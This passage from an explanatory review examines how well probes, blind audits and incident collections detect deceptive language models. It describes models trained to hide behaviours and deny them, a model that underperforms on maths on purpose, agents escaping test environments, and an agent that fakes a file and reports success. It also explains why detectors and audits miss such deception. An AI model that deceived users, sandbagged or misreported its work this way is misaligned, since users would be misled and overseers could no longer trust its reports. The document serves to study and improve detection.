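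This is much better evidence than a score on a random split. The test also has a control, because steps before the agent begins the side task count as honest. A probe that responded only to the secret instructions would have raised false alarms on those steps.

But the agents were still following orders, so the objection about instructed deception applies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the 1% threshold on the test data, and for a second set of agent tasks they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid too many false alarms. A developer would not have known to ask about a failure they did not expect. The test's 700 runs also cover only 14 scenarios. A probe that worked in all 14 could still fail in up to 19% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence.

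They also reused seven of the hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues' study and added an eighth, training a separate probe for each model. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at maths. However, a much simpler method did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probes' 0.908. It compared how likely the model itself was to answer "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had told the truth.

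Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the aim when talking to free customers. If so, the probe may be correct not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested only the free plan would still approve a model that misleads business customers.

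The same study includes one kind of falsehood that the researchers did not plant. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This suggests that probes can detect falsehoods that come from a developer's own training. The task was relatively easy, though, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers that another model had rated as clearly false or clearly true.

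### Looking for an aim without knowing what it is

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and an auditor has to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. The auditor was an AI agent that was told the model had a hidden behaviour, but not which one. It questioned the model and then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

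With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text outside the usual chat format, raised the average to 58.0%. With this tool, the agent succeeded about 85% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which implies a rate of about 31% on models that had learned from example conversations. Nobody knows which of these two groups a model with a naturally acquired aim would resemble more.

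A success shows that the auditor can find an aim of roughly this kind when one is known to exist. Because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the test can't measure how often the auditor would accuse a harmless model. False accusations are a particular concern with Llama 3.3 70B. When Cooney and colleagues asked the original model, before any such training, about four of these behaviours, 17.5% to 20% of its answers were false confessions.

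Allowing the auditor ten guesses also makes the audit easier. If the auditor knew the list of 14 behaviours, it could pick ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, more often than it did with the best tool. A real auditor has no such list and doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

### Incidents from real use

Researchers could instead test detectors on deception they did not plant. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite three 2026 reports of incidents in which agents escaped from closed test environments, broke into the systems of companies and governments, or tried to mislead people. One, by the research organisation Transluce, describes rogue agent activity and hacking attempts found on urlquery.net, a public service for scanning web addresses. Searching that site can reveal only agents that left traces there.

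Incidents have an advantage as test cases because an agent's actions can reveal what it knew. If it deleted a file and then told the user that the file was missing, the log is enough to establish that it knew why. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases but warn that they can be even harder to label than planted ones, since an apparent deception may have many other explanations, including a mistake.

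The larger problem is that the collection may leave out deception that is hard to spot. Suppose agents deceive people 100 times, leaving an obvious trace in only 20 cases. A detector catches 90% of the obvious cases and 10% of the rest. If only the obvious cases become public, the detector will appear to catch 90% of deception when it actually catches 26%. The bias is worse if a similar detector found the incidents, much as a disk failure predictor looks perfect when the operator records every disk it flags as having failed.

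Collections of recorded incidents are least likely to include successful deception. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to forward a return label that it couldn't open. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. Another agent admitted the problem and got a lower score for task completion. Outside an experiment, the first agent's user might have blamed the shop when the label didn't work, and no one would have recorded an incident. Companies may also keep incidents private, and no collection can include a failure that requires an opportunity no agent has yet had.

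The less often a model deceives, the fewer deceptive runs it produces for testing a detector. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived the user in 114 of the 459 runs that the judge could decide, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. If those 472 runs were independent, the true rate for Claude Opus 5 could still be as high as 0.6%, but they include no deceptive runs for testing a detector on that model.
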